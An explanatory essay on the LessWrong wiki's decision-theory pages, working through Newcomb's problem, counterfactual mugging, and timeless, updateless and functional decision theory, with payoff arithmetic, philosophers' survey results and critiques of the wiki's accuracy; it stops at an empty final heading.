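# The LessWrong wiki's pages on decision theory: Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, and timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

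## The wiki and its pages on Newcomb's problem

The LessWrong wiki is the reference section of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Forum members write and edit its articles, most of which explain terms used in the forum's posts. Several articles concern decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Two of these describe thought experiments, Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Others explain theories of choice. Yudkowsky, the programmer Wei Dai and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed these theories as improvements on the ones that philosophers teach.

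The wiki began as a separate site running on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. In September 2020 the LessWrong team started moving its contents to the main site, where an article can also serve as a tag, a label with a list of the posts filed under it. The lists in Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* total 573 pages, though the team later deleted or merged a few. Of these, 386 became plain articles and 76 became new tags. The other 111, including Newcomb's problem, covered subjects that already had a tag on the main site. For these, the team combined the edit histories of the old page and the tag, and asked volunteers to merge the two texts by hand.

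On 20 February 2025, the wiki gained pages from Arbital, a would-be successor to Wikipedia that shut down in 2017. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it. According to the announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team and MIRI carried out the transfer. Anyone may still edit the wiki, but the team set "a substantially higher bar" for changes to the better imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. A critic who wants large changes can write a rival version, which the site shows as a separate tab (a "lens") and ranks by readers' likes.

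So LessWrong had two articles on Newcomb's problem, the tag page and Arbital's. By April 2026, LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem* page opened with Arbital's text rather than the tag page's, and listed the tagged posts below it.

### The problem and its arithmetic

A predictor, which the wiki calls Omega, sets two boxes before a player. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in it if and only if it predicted that the player would take box B alone. Omega then leaves. The player may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega has been right in every trial so far. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the number of trials as 67, and LessWrong's December 2024 tag page gives it as 100.

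The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Jack Spencer's review of the 2018 essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's report of trying it on friends and students. Almost everyone found the answer obvious, but they seemed to "divide almost evenly" over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probability to use. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the two main answers as formulas, where a is an act, o is an outcome and u(o) is the outcome's value.

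Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of a = Σ u(o) × P(o | a)

Causal decision theory (CDT): value of a = Σ u(o) × P(a □→ o)

P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if you learn that you performed the act. P(a □→ o) is the probability that the outcome would follow if you were to perform the act, with everything before it held fixed. A standard pair of sentences shows the difference. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stronger claim, and most people doubt it.

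Let money stand for utility, and let p be the chance that Omega has predicted correctly, whether the player takes one box or two. On EDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 dollars, because a two-boxer finds the million only when Omega has predicted wrongly. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Both the old wiki and the tag page give the example of a human psychologist who is right 65% of the time. With that predictor, one-boxing is worth $650,000 and two-boxing $351,000.

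For CDT, let q be the player's credence that box B is already full. Taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and Omega's accuracy doesn't affect the difference.

The 65% example needs a little more care than the wiki gives it, because 65% accuracy overall doesn't guarantee that EDT recommends one-boxing. EDT recommends it only if a full box is more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than 0.001. Suppose that 65% of people one-box and the psychologist predicts one-boxing for everybody. The psychologist is right 65% of the time, but the opaque box is always full, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

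### From two intuitions to a verdict

LessWrong Wiki's *Newcomb's problem*, the page on the old site, treats the puzzle as a clash between two habits of thought that seldom come apart. Its account is a paraphrase of *Good and Real*, a book by Gary Drescher. One habit is to act so as to bring about the outcomes you want, given what you can rationally expect, and this favors one-boxing. The other is to act only if your action will alter the outcome, and this favors two-boxing, since nothing the player does now can alter what is in the box. (The labels are the reverse of the later ones: the million goes in box A.)

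This is a fair way to introduce the problem, but it contains one mistake. The two-boxer's reasoning ends by saying that two-boxing has "strictly greater expected utility", which is true only on the causal calculation. On the evidential calculation, two-boxing comes out almost $300,000 worse than one-boxing in the page's own example of the psychologist.

The wiki's earlier editors added the psychologist to answer people who dismiss the problem because no being like Omega could exist. By December 2024 someone had added a rejoinder to the tag page, arguing that no agent could predict every agent with 65% accuracy while also predicting its own next act and then doing the opposite. That is true, but the example only requires a psychologist who predicts other people moderately well, and the contradiction doesn't rule that out.

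The tag page was also far less neutral than its predecessor. It first gives the case for two-boxing correctly, explaining that the boxes are already set, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever Omega has done. It then says that people who reason this way make little money because their reasoning "ignores the connection between the agent and Omega's prediction", and that switching from one-boxing to two-boxing loses $999,000. In the edit log in *Newcomb's Problem* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, this passage appears after the tagging of a post from 4 February 2022, so it is no older than that. A later edit added the verdicts of CDT, EDT and functional decision theory, a newer theory from Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Nate Soares that also recommends one-boxing.

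Whether the $999,000 is right depends on what "switching" means. A typical one-boxer wins $999,000 more than a typical two-boxer. But Omega has already filled one box or left it empty by the time a player chooses, so a player who switches from one box to two doesn't change the contents and gains $1,000. The tag page uses causal language about what a player's switching results in, but its number comes from comparing different people.

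The passage would refute one kind of dominance reasoning. A student might argue that, whether she passes or fails, she'll be happier not having studied. She forgets that studying affects whether she passes. Two-boxers know about this mistake. Nozick's version of the argument applies dominance where the act has no influence on the states in question, and Newcomb's problem meets that condition by design. One-boxers can answer that the test should be probability rather than influence. This is where the two sides actually disagree, and the tag page asserts an answer without arguing for it.

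Two-boxers acknowledge the connection too. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, answers the taunt in his title. He concedes that one-boxers have their millions and two-boxers their thousands, and says two-boxers foresaw this: "We knew what to expect." He replies that he never had a choice about the million. The box was already empty when he came to choose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes the moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper gave one of the first full statements of CDT. They conclude that if someone good at predicting behavior rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will do well. Lewis prefers to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the choice causes the reward.

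Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this moral, and he concludes with regret that they don't. Suppose the predictor now leaves the million only when it foresees the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns taking one box, one-boxers will find the million, so one-boxing is very good news and EDT recommends it after all. The same reasoning applies if EDT condemns taking both. If EDT is indifferent, it condemns neither choice, so the million never appears and the extra $1,000 makes EDT favor taking both boxes. So nobody can openly promise riches for defying EDT. Lewis calls the result "a standoff", because one-boxers can consistently go on believing that foreseeable poverty counts against a theory, and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

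That is much less than the tag page claims for its own side. LessWrong itself also hosts a similar criticism. Yudkowsky looks for the agents who leave with the most money and works out from them what is reasonable. The post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* objects that somebody could reward you for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, and the belief would still be badly reasoned.

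### What a one-boxer can say back

Two-boxers often defend their choice by controlling for opportunity. Among players whose box held the same amount when they chose, the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. According to Spencer, the philosopher Arif Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison has to control for opportunity but disputes what counts as one. Two-boxers count what a player would have got by acting otherwise, whereas Ahmed counts the outcomes in which the player's confidence varies with what the player currently intends. By Ahmed's measure, everyone who faces a reliable but fallible Omega has the same opportunities, and the one-boxers are richer on average.

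Spencer objects that if this were the right measure, you could give poor people better opportunities just by deluding them into thinking that hard work would make them rich. The example does count against Ahmed's measure as a general account of equal opportunity. It seems to me weaker against one-boxing, because a player who has seen Omega's record isn't deluded.

Another objection concerns the conditionals CDT relies on. Suppose you are in fact going to take one box. Gibbard and Harper hold that, even if the predictor never errs, it is false that the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing if you had been going to two-box. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals work this way. We happily say of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep that he would have gone to bed at ten if he had got up at six. But the paper lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate the meaning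 they need, which seems right, since the dispute is over which conditional should guide a choice.

Later papers have not settled the dispute. *Richness and rationality* defends Lewis's view that the argument from riches does not resolve the debate over CDT. In *Riches and Rationality*, J. Dmitri Gallow has a two-boxer revise CDT under questioning until she concludes that the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it.

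### The 2016 claim and the surveys

Readers now see Arbital's page, which is more careful than the tag page it replaced. It gives each side's argument in a few lines and then summarizes the state of opinion. According to the page, the most common academic view "as of 2016" was that the problem exposes the split between EDT and CDT, and that CDT is correct. The page adds that others dispute both points, most recently defenders of logical decision theories (Yudkowsky's and related theories), which recommend one-boxing. The "as of 2016" sentence was still on LessWrong in October 2026.

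David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers on the question in 2009 and 2020. The overall 2020 figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and the breakdown by specialism comes from a LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
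| Departments comparable to 2009, 2020 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| All decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Decision theorists in comparable departments, 2020 | 22 | 23% | 73% |

The 2009 percentages look low because they include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, whom the 2020 percentages leave out. Among those who picked a side, about 60% chose two boxes in 2009, and about the same share did in the comparable departments in 2020. According to the LessWrong post, two-boxing became more common among decision theorists in those departments between the surveys, though this is based on only 31 and 22 answers. The post's author, a one-boxer, calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong".

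So the 2016 claim holds up well for specialists, who favor two boxes by more than three to one. Among philosophers in general, two-boxing is more common than one-boxing, but neither has a majority. The surveys also asked about boxes and not about theories, and a two-boxer can reject CDT. Spencer, who sides with the two-boxers on opportunity, argues against CDT with a case he calls Frustrating Boxes. An envelope holds $40, and one of two opaque boxes holds $100. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in whichever box you weren't going to take, or tossed a coin if it expected you to take the envelope. If you think the boxes are equally likely to hold the money, CDT values each at $50 and rules out the envelope, yet people who take a box almost always get nothing.

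Arbital's history is less reliable than its report of opinion. It describes EDT as first written down "by historical accident", with ordinary conditional probability in the formula because that is how people usually condition. But according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a later book, most philosophers already knew Richard Jeffrey's decision theory by 1969. That theory averages payoffs weighted by their probability conditional on the act, and Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between it and dominance. "Accident" understates the importance of EDT's formula, which was central to an established theory.

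The page does say that its section on the rival theories "does not remotely do justice to the vast literature". An editor cut the words that once followed, "so this page still needs work", according to the revision history on the Alignment Forum.

### Arbital's introduction for philosophers

Arbital's introduction for analytic philosophers, which is marked as a draft, gives the fuller account of academic theory. Readers' comments on it are now on LessWrong, and some are substantive.

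The introduction gives the evidential formula and describes it as "widely agreed to be wrong", which is fair of decision theorists but too strong for philosophers as a whole. One commenter replies that the formula is correct because it is the standard expression for an expected value, and that problems arise only when people fail to condition on everything they know. The commenter is right about the mathematics, but that doesn't settle which expected value an agent should maximize. The same commenter calls P(a □→ o) meaningless because classical propositional logic has no counterfactual conditional. This objection is weaker, because causal decision theorists use a richer logic in which such conditionals are true or false and so can have probabilities.

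The exchange over toxoplasmosis matters more. To show EDT going wrong, the introduction supposes that a parasite makes people like cats more. A healthy cat sits in front of you, and an observer who saw you pet it would think you 10% more likely to have the parasite. According to the introduction, EDT therefore advises you not to pet the cat, although petting it can't infect you. A commenter points out that you already know how much you like cats. Once you have felt the urge to pet this one, actually petting it gives you no further evidence that you are infected. Philosophers call this the tickle defense. Further down, Arbital makes a very similar point in support of functional decision theory, which it favors. It says an agent following that theory would know its own algorithm, and so would "have already updated about toxoplasmosis", but it doesn't make the same allowance for an agent following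 EDT.

The introduction has a stronger argument against CDT than the taunt about riches. Suppose the player starts out two-thirds confident that box B is full. Winnings are taxed at 50%, but the player can make them tax-free for $900. A player following CDT takes both boxes and pays the fee, expecting about $667,000 with it and about $334,000 without it. But Omega has foreseen the two-boxing and left box B empty, so the player goes home with $100 instead of the $500 they would have had without paying the fee. Two-boxers can't reply that the extra money was never available, because the player could have taken both boxes and kept the extra $400 by skipping the fee.

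They can answer that a player who notices which way the choice is going should revise that two-thirds before acting. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, requires something similar. According to Spencer, he holds that a rational agent must reach a psychological equilibrium before acting. According to the introduction, this revision can fail. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever of two cities it has predicted the agent will be in. Deciding to go to one city is therefore a reason to prefer the other, and an agent who keeps updating never settles. If the agent settles on a coin toss instead, it wrongly expects a 50% chance of survival.

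One commenter says the introduction misstates Lewis. The introduction gives the "majority view" on why one-boxers are rich, which is that evidential agents "only seem to win" because they are managing the news, choosing acts for what they reveal rather than what they cause. The commenter objects that on Lewis's view they really do win, because the setup rewards them in advance for being the kind of agent who one-boxes, and that the charge of irrationality is separate. (The commenter writes "two-boxing" at one point but must mean one-boxing.) Lewis's paper supports the commenter, since he grants there, without qualification, that one-boxers get their millions.

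The introduction is better later, where it quotes Joyce at length. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were like Irene, who refuses the extra $1,000 and is rich. Joyce writes that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Arbital's reply is that Omega doesn't care why anyone takes one box. It would also fill the box for a player who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically, so it can hardly be prejudiced against one theory of rationality. Lewis could accept all of that and still take both boxes, because his complaint wasn't about Omega's motives, and the million is already either in the box or not by the time he chooses.

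## Timeless and updateless decision theory, and counterfactual mugging

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends one-boxing even though box B is already full or empty. CDT compares physical acts, whereas TDT compares the possible outputs of the computation that leads to the act, and Omega may have run that same computation.

Suppose someone in Paris and someone in Lima enter the same long sum into pocket calculators. Neither calculator affects the other, yet you can learn what one displays by reading the other. You could know how both calculators work and which keys were pressed, and still be unsure of the answer until you did the sum. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) represents this kind of uncertainty in a causal network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. He adds nodes for the results of abstract computations and treats the agent's decision as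 one of them.

In Newcomb's problem, let C be the output of the player's reasoning about the boxes. One arrow runs from C to the player's act. Another runs from C to Omega's prediction, because Omega predicted by working through the same reasoning. A third runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. The player considers each value of C. If C is "one box", Omega predicted one-boxing and filled box B, so the player gets $1,000,000. If C is "both boxes", Omega predicted that and left box B empty, so the player gets $1,000. The player therefore takes one box. A player following CDT varies only the act, which has no arrow to the prediction, and so takes both.

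The argument works only if the predictor shares the player's computation. The old LessWrong wiki's page *Timeless decision theory* supposes that Omega simulates the player, which makes the arrow from C to the prediction easy to accept. A psychologist who predicts from age and profession runs no such simulation, so the arrow is missing and TDT recommends taking both boxes, however good the psychologist's record.

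Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem without giving bad medical advice. His test case is a gene that causes throat abscesses and makes people more likely to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but it lowers the risk of death whether or not you have it. TDT recommends chewing because the agent's decision computation has no effect on the gene.

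Gibbard and Harper had said that the two kinds of problem share a structure. Yudkowsky replies with a preliminary argument about commitment. If players following CDT could irrevocably resolve to one-box before Omega examined them, they would, since the resolution would cause Omega to fill the box. They would have no reason to swear off gum in advance, because a resolution can't remove a gene. This separates the cases, but a two-boxer can accept it and still take both boxes, because taking only one after Omega's examination doesn't cause the million to appear.

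### The 2025 revision

According to the old page, TDT also wins in other cases, including the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The page says that TDT doesn't win at counterfactual mugging but doesn't explain why. It describes TDT and updateless decision theory (UDT) as promising theories that each have problem cases.

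The researcher Abram Demski added new paragraphs on 21 February 2025, the day after the Arbital import, according to the edit log in AI Alignment Forum's *Timeless Decision Theory*. The old account remains below them on LessWrong's current page. Demski gives the reason missing from that account, which is that TDT updates on its observations before it calculates expected utility, so it counts a policy's benefits only in "the current branch" and misses those in other branches. He calls this "the fundamental mistake of TDT" and says UDT is "clearly superior" in such cases.

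His diagnosis casts doubt on a claim he left unchanged, that TDT wins at Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveler only if the driver foresees that the traveler will pay once they reach town. By then, the traveler has already observed the rescue. If updating makes TDT choose wrongly in the mugging, the page should explain why it doesn't do the same here.

### The mugging

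Whether updating is a mistake depends on what you should do in a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed to LessWrong's readers in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which is honest and predicts reliably, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

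Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. Nesov notes that someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay, but you learn of the game only after the toss. His postscript rules out two other reasons to pay by stipulating that Omega will never come back and that, even if many parallel worlds exist, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them.

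One commenter argues for paying by imagining the reverse case, in which Omega says you would have received $10,000 if it hadn't foreseen that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when asked. An opponent can grant the wish and still refuse, because wanting a disposition beforehand isn't the same as having a reason to act on it afterwards. On this view, paying is the best policy but not the best act when Omega asks for the money.

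Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) argues against that truce. Demski sees an agent as a collection of related decisions with "a continuity of purpose", so it makes little sense to grade each decision alone. That is a good reason to want your decisions to fit together, but it is less clear that they have to fit with the interests of a self who would have existed only if the coin had landed the other way.

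Another commenter invents No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. Being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter who does this sum gets 9/29, about 0.31, by setting Omega's fee at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

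Defenders of paying reply that Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. But someone who tells you to ignore the evidence that the coin landed tails can't simply rely on the evidence that Omega exists. A better reply is that a being that rewards payers is as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. Even then, the case for paying depends on the probabilities you assigned before observing anything.

### The symmetric version

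LessWrong's current wiki page, *Counterfactual Mugging*, includes a variant that Chris Leong and a user called cousin_it proposed independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. Someone who always refuses gets nothing, and according to the page, so does an "updateful" agent, which revises its beliefs based on what it sees before choosing.

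This counts against the view that a result you know didn't happen should never affect your choice, but it doesn't settle Nesov's problem. You can adopt a policy of paying in the symmetric game because it makes you richer however the coin lands, and still refuse in the original, where paying after tails loses you $100 and gains you nothing. The page later distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where the updateless choice benefits the agent in its actual situation, from "mixed-upside" cases such as Nesov's, where the benefit goes to other possible selves.

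An updateful agent might also pay in the symmetric game. If it is confident that it would decide the same way on heads as on tails, paying now is strong evidence that Omega predicted it would pay in the other case. The page's claim holds only for an agent that does not treat its payment as evidence of that prediction.

### Choosing before you look

By August 2009, Wei Dai had a theory that recommends paying. In his *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S. S considers what would happen in every world program it cares about if it answered X with Y. A "mathematical intuition" supplies the probabilities, and Dai leaves how it works as an open problem.

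McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as a formula, which amounts to this:

UDT 1.0: on input X, return the Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of the world programs, U(E) is its value, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent answers X with Y.

Dai's version of the mugging gives the player $100 to start with and asks for the money on heads. If we swap heads and tails to match Nesov's version, a payer ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. A refuser keeps $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950. When S sees tails, it learns which of its answers it is now choosing, but it still gives the heads world a weight of one half. In the 2010 post *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it writes that "You're all your copies at once" until you learn which one you are, and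 that even learning that the coin landed tails changes nothing in the mugging.

LessWrong's current page on UDT starts with EDT's formula, which conditions on both the agent's observations and its act, and then says that UDT 1.0 "simply drops the observations". This is right about updating, since S never sets the probability of the heads world to zero, but it isn't literally true, because an agent that dropped its observations altogether would have to do the same thing whatever it saw.

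Dai's post illustrates the difference with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the earlier draws as input and has to give the probability of red. S answers 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as an ordinary Bayesian would, because its answer to a given sequence of draws affects its score only in the worlds where that sequence comes up.

### From single answers to whole policies

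In February 2010 Dai described a flaw in this first version. In his example, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy picks A or B, and each gets $10 if they pick differently. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options earn nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, A and B look equally good, so it may as well pick A. Copy 2 can reach A by the same reasoning, and then neither gets anything.

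Dai's repair was to have the agent choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible input, and then carry out its part:

UDT 1.1: find the policy f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

Here the agent compares four policies, two of which have the copies choose different letters. If both copies break the tie between these two in the same way, they choose the same policy and collect their money.

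In the wiki's example, you show an agent a coin and offer it $10 or $20, but it gets nothing unless its choice matches the one it would have made had the coin shown its other side. Suppose an agent following UDT 1.0 treats that other choice as independent of its own and gives it a probability r of being $10. Choosing $10 is then worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so the agent picks $10 whenever r is above 2/3. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies. Always choosing $10 is worth $10, always choosing $20 is worth $20, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so it always picks $20. The page is therefore right that UDT 1.0 can go wrong here "depending on its prior", though it doesn't give the threshold.

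### How well the pages hold up

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page used to give a quite different account of UDT. It still had the old text on 13 January 2024, according to its revision history, and had the new text by 10 January 2025.

The revision was an improvement. The older text, which survives in a copy of LessWrong's page, included the complaint that EDT "ignores the distinction between causation and correlation". EDT's defenders know the difference, and they use the tickle defense to answer the problem of misleading correlations.

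The older text also traced UDT 1.1 to a "valuable insight from EDT", that an agent may not fully control its own algorithm and has to gather evidence about it. It cited McAllister for this, but his note doesn't make that claim. He does mention a set of policies that the algorithm "may (for all it knows) be implementing", and an editor may have read too much into those words. The old text's next sentence correctly explained that UDT 1.0 searches over actions and UDT 1.1 over policies.

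The rewritten page motivates UDT with dynamic inconsistency, wanting one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Suppose Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals a little anyway. Under CDT she lets it go, because revenge now would only leave her worse off. Under UDT she may carry out the threat, if people seldom steal from someone who carries out such threats. The example shows clearly what choosing by policy involves, but it makes UDT look less appealing than counterfactual mugging does.

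The counterfactual mugging page says, as it did on the old wiki, that TDT's answer "seems undefined". But the TDT page says TDT fails on this problem, and the older UDT page said TDT doesn't pay. Those two pages are right, given how they define TDT. The mugging page also reports Yudkowsky's argument for paying if Omega keeps coming back, but the original problem rules out repeat visits, so the argument doesn't help with it.

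Its treatment of EDT is also muddled. The page says EDT considers "any kind of connection" and concludes that EDT refuses to pay, but counting every connection would, if anything, favor paying. EDT refuses because the agent has already conditioned on tails. When the page compares Nesov's problem with the symmetric one, it says the updateless agent comes out ahead only on tails, but by its own statement of the problem, that agent loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads.

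According to LessWrong's mugging page, people generally agree that you should commit to paying if you can do so in advance. This is an error, because CDT disagrees in a case described in a footnote on the UDT page. If Omega has already scanned the player but the player hasn't yet learned how the coin landed, an agent following CDT treats the prediction as fixed. It refuses to commit, because it would lose $50 on average and gain nothing. Before the scan, it would have agreed, because committing could still influence the prediction. An agent following EDT agrees to commit at either time, as long as it thinks its decision correlates with Omega's prediction.

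The UDT page also allows for an agent that suspects it is the simulation inside Omega. Such an agent can pay under CDT or EDT. With Nesov's payoffs, a credence of about 1% in being the simulation is enough, provided the simulated player cares about the real one's winnings.

Arbital's page on updateless theories, as the AI Alignment Forum carries it, credits Nesov as UDT's co-inventor, while the wiki's UDT page names only Dai. It also treats TDT more favorably, giving each theory a class of problems that count as fair tests. For TDT, these are problems in which your payoff depends only on how you respond to what you actually observed. The mugging isn't one of them, because on heads Omega pays you for how you would have responded to tails. By that standard TDT is narrower than UDT, which is a milder criticism than "fundamental mistake".

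### What UDT leaves open

Dai now has more doubts about UDT than appear on the wiki. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he says he isn't certain that UDT is even on the right track, lists seven problems and calls most of them "wide open". One concerns a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. When agents are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better, because they defect against partners who cooperate. Anyone who argues against CDT because its agents end up with less money in Newcomb's problem therefore has to explain why their doing better here isn't an argument for it.

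Another problem is the commitment race, in which each agent has a reason to commit before thinking about the other. Alice's threat works if Bob responds to it, but Bob could first commit to stealing no matter what she threatens. Dai sees no clear way to make the obvious updateless remedy work. He also points out that UDT doesn't accommodate caring about yourself in particular, as people seem to do, and that it assumes agents can read their own source code, which people can't.

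Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) addresses a different problem, whether an agent that never updates can learn what people value. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and a machine will soon be able to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out and then making what they value is worth 95 on average, while making rainbows regardless is worth 50, so UDT recommends finding out.

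People might value their preferred thing, rainbows or puppies, just as much in the counterfactual world as in the actual one. Always making rainbows would then be worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, an average of 100. Learning which they value would still be worth 95, so UDT would recommend making rainbows even after the machine has learned that people want puppies.

Demski's solution is to have the two hypotheses bargain. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from an agent that updates, and the agent picks the policy that maximizes the product of their gains above that level. This rules out making only rainbows, since the puppy hypothesis would get nothing. One commenter objects that if people really do care equally about both worlds, making rainbows is correct, because it produces more of what they may want. Demski answers that the aim is to serve people's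 true values, not their current estimate of them. He also admits that the rule has a serious limitation when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product can't rise above zero and the rule stops favoring improvements for any other hypothesis.

The text of the UDT page mentions neither commitment races nor the trouble with learning, though it does warn that nobody has properly formalized logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of computations. Both posts are listed below the text. The learning problem also appears on a separate LessWrong page, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026 and which concedes that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

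## Functional decision theory and its academic critics

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares set out to explain these ideas to academic philosophers under a new name, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent following FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two physical systems that compute the same function. If the function's output were different, both systems would behave differently. The calculators in Paris and Lima are related in this way. If both were pink, their colors would not have this relation, because buying a green calculator in Paris would have left the one in Lima pink.

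The paper writes EDT, CDT and FDT in the same form. Each picks the option a with the highest expected value of V, the worth of the outcome:

EDT: E(V | a, x)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities and G is a diagram of what depends on what. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream and leaves everything else unchanged. CDT applies it to the physical act, and FDT applies it to the function's output. EDT and CDT take x as given, whereas in FDT x only identifies which of the function's outputs the agent is choosing.

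The difficulty is that a function has its outputs by necessity. If FDT actually outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that would revise the agent's beliefs to fit such a supposition, but admit that they don't know how to define it. They avoid this problem by giving the agent a completed diagram, G. They say that working out such a diagram from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

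### The hitchhiker and the smoker

FDT gives a different answer from both CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. In the paper's version, a traveler stranded in the desert values survival at $1,000,000. A driver offers a ride for $1,000, payable in the city, and can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise to pay is honest. Once in the city, an agent following CDT won't pay, because paying costs $1,000 and achieves nothing. An agent following EDT won't pay either, because it has already conditioned on being in the city. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

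An FDT agent compares two outputs for the situation "I have reached the city". If the output is "pay", the driver almost certainly gives the ride, and the expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If the output is "don't pay", the agent survives only when the driver misjudges it, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The agent therefore pays, even though it can see that it is safe. The formula still includes the case in which the driver left it behind.

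In the smoking lesion problem, FDT agrees with CDT. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If only people with the lesion smoke, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so it recommends refraining. FDT recommends smoking because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function.

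Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters the agent from smoking wouldn't exist. EDT's defenders can also use the tickle defense. The problem is still the wiki's only example of FDT doing better than EDT in which CDT does not also lose.

The paper gives a better example. An honest predictor knows whether termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't. Once you have the letter, paying is certain evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends paying, however well you know yourself. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites, so people who refuse have the same risk of an infestation and keep their $1,000. CDT and FDT both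 recommend refusing.

### What "outperforms" means

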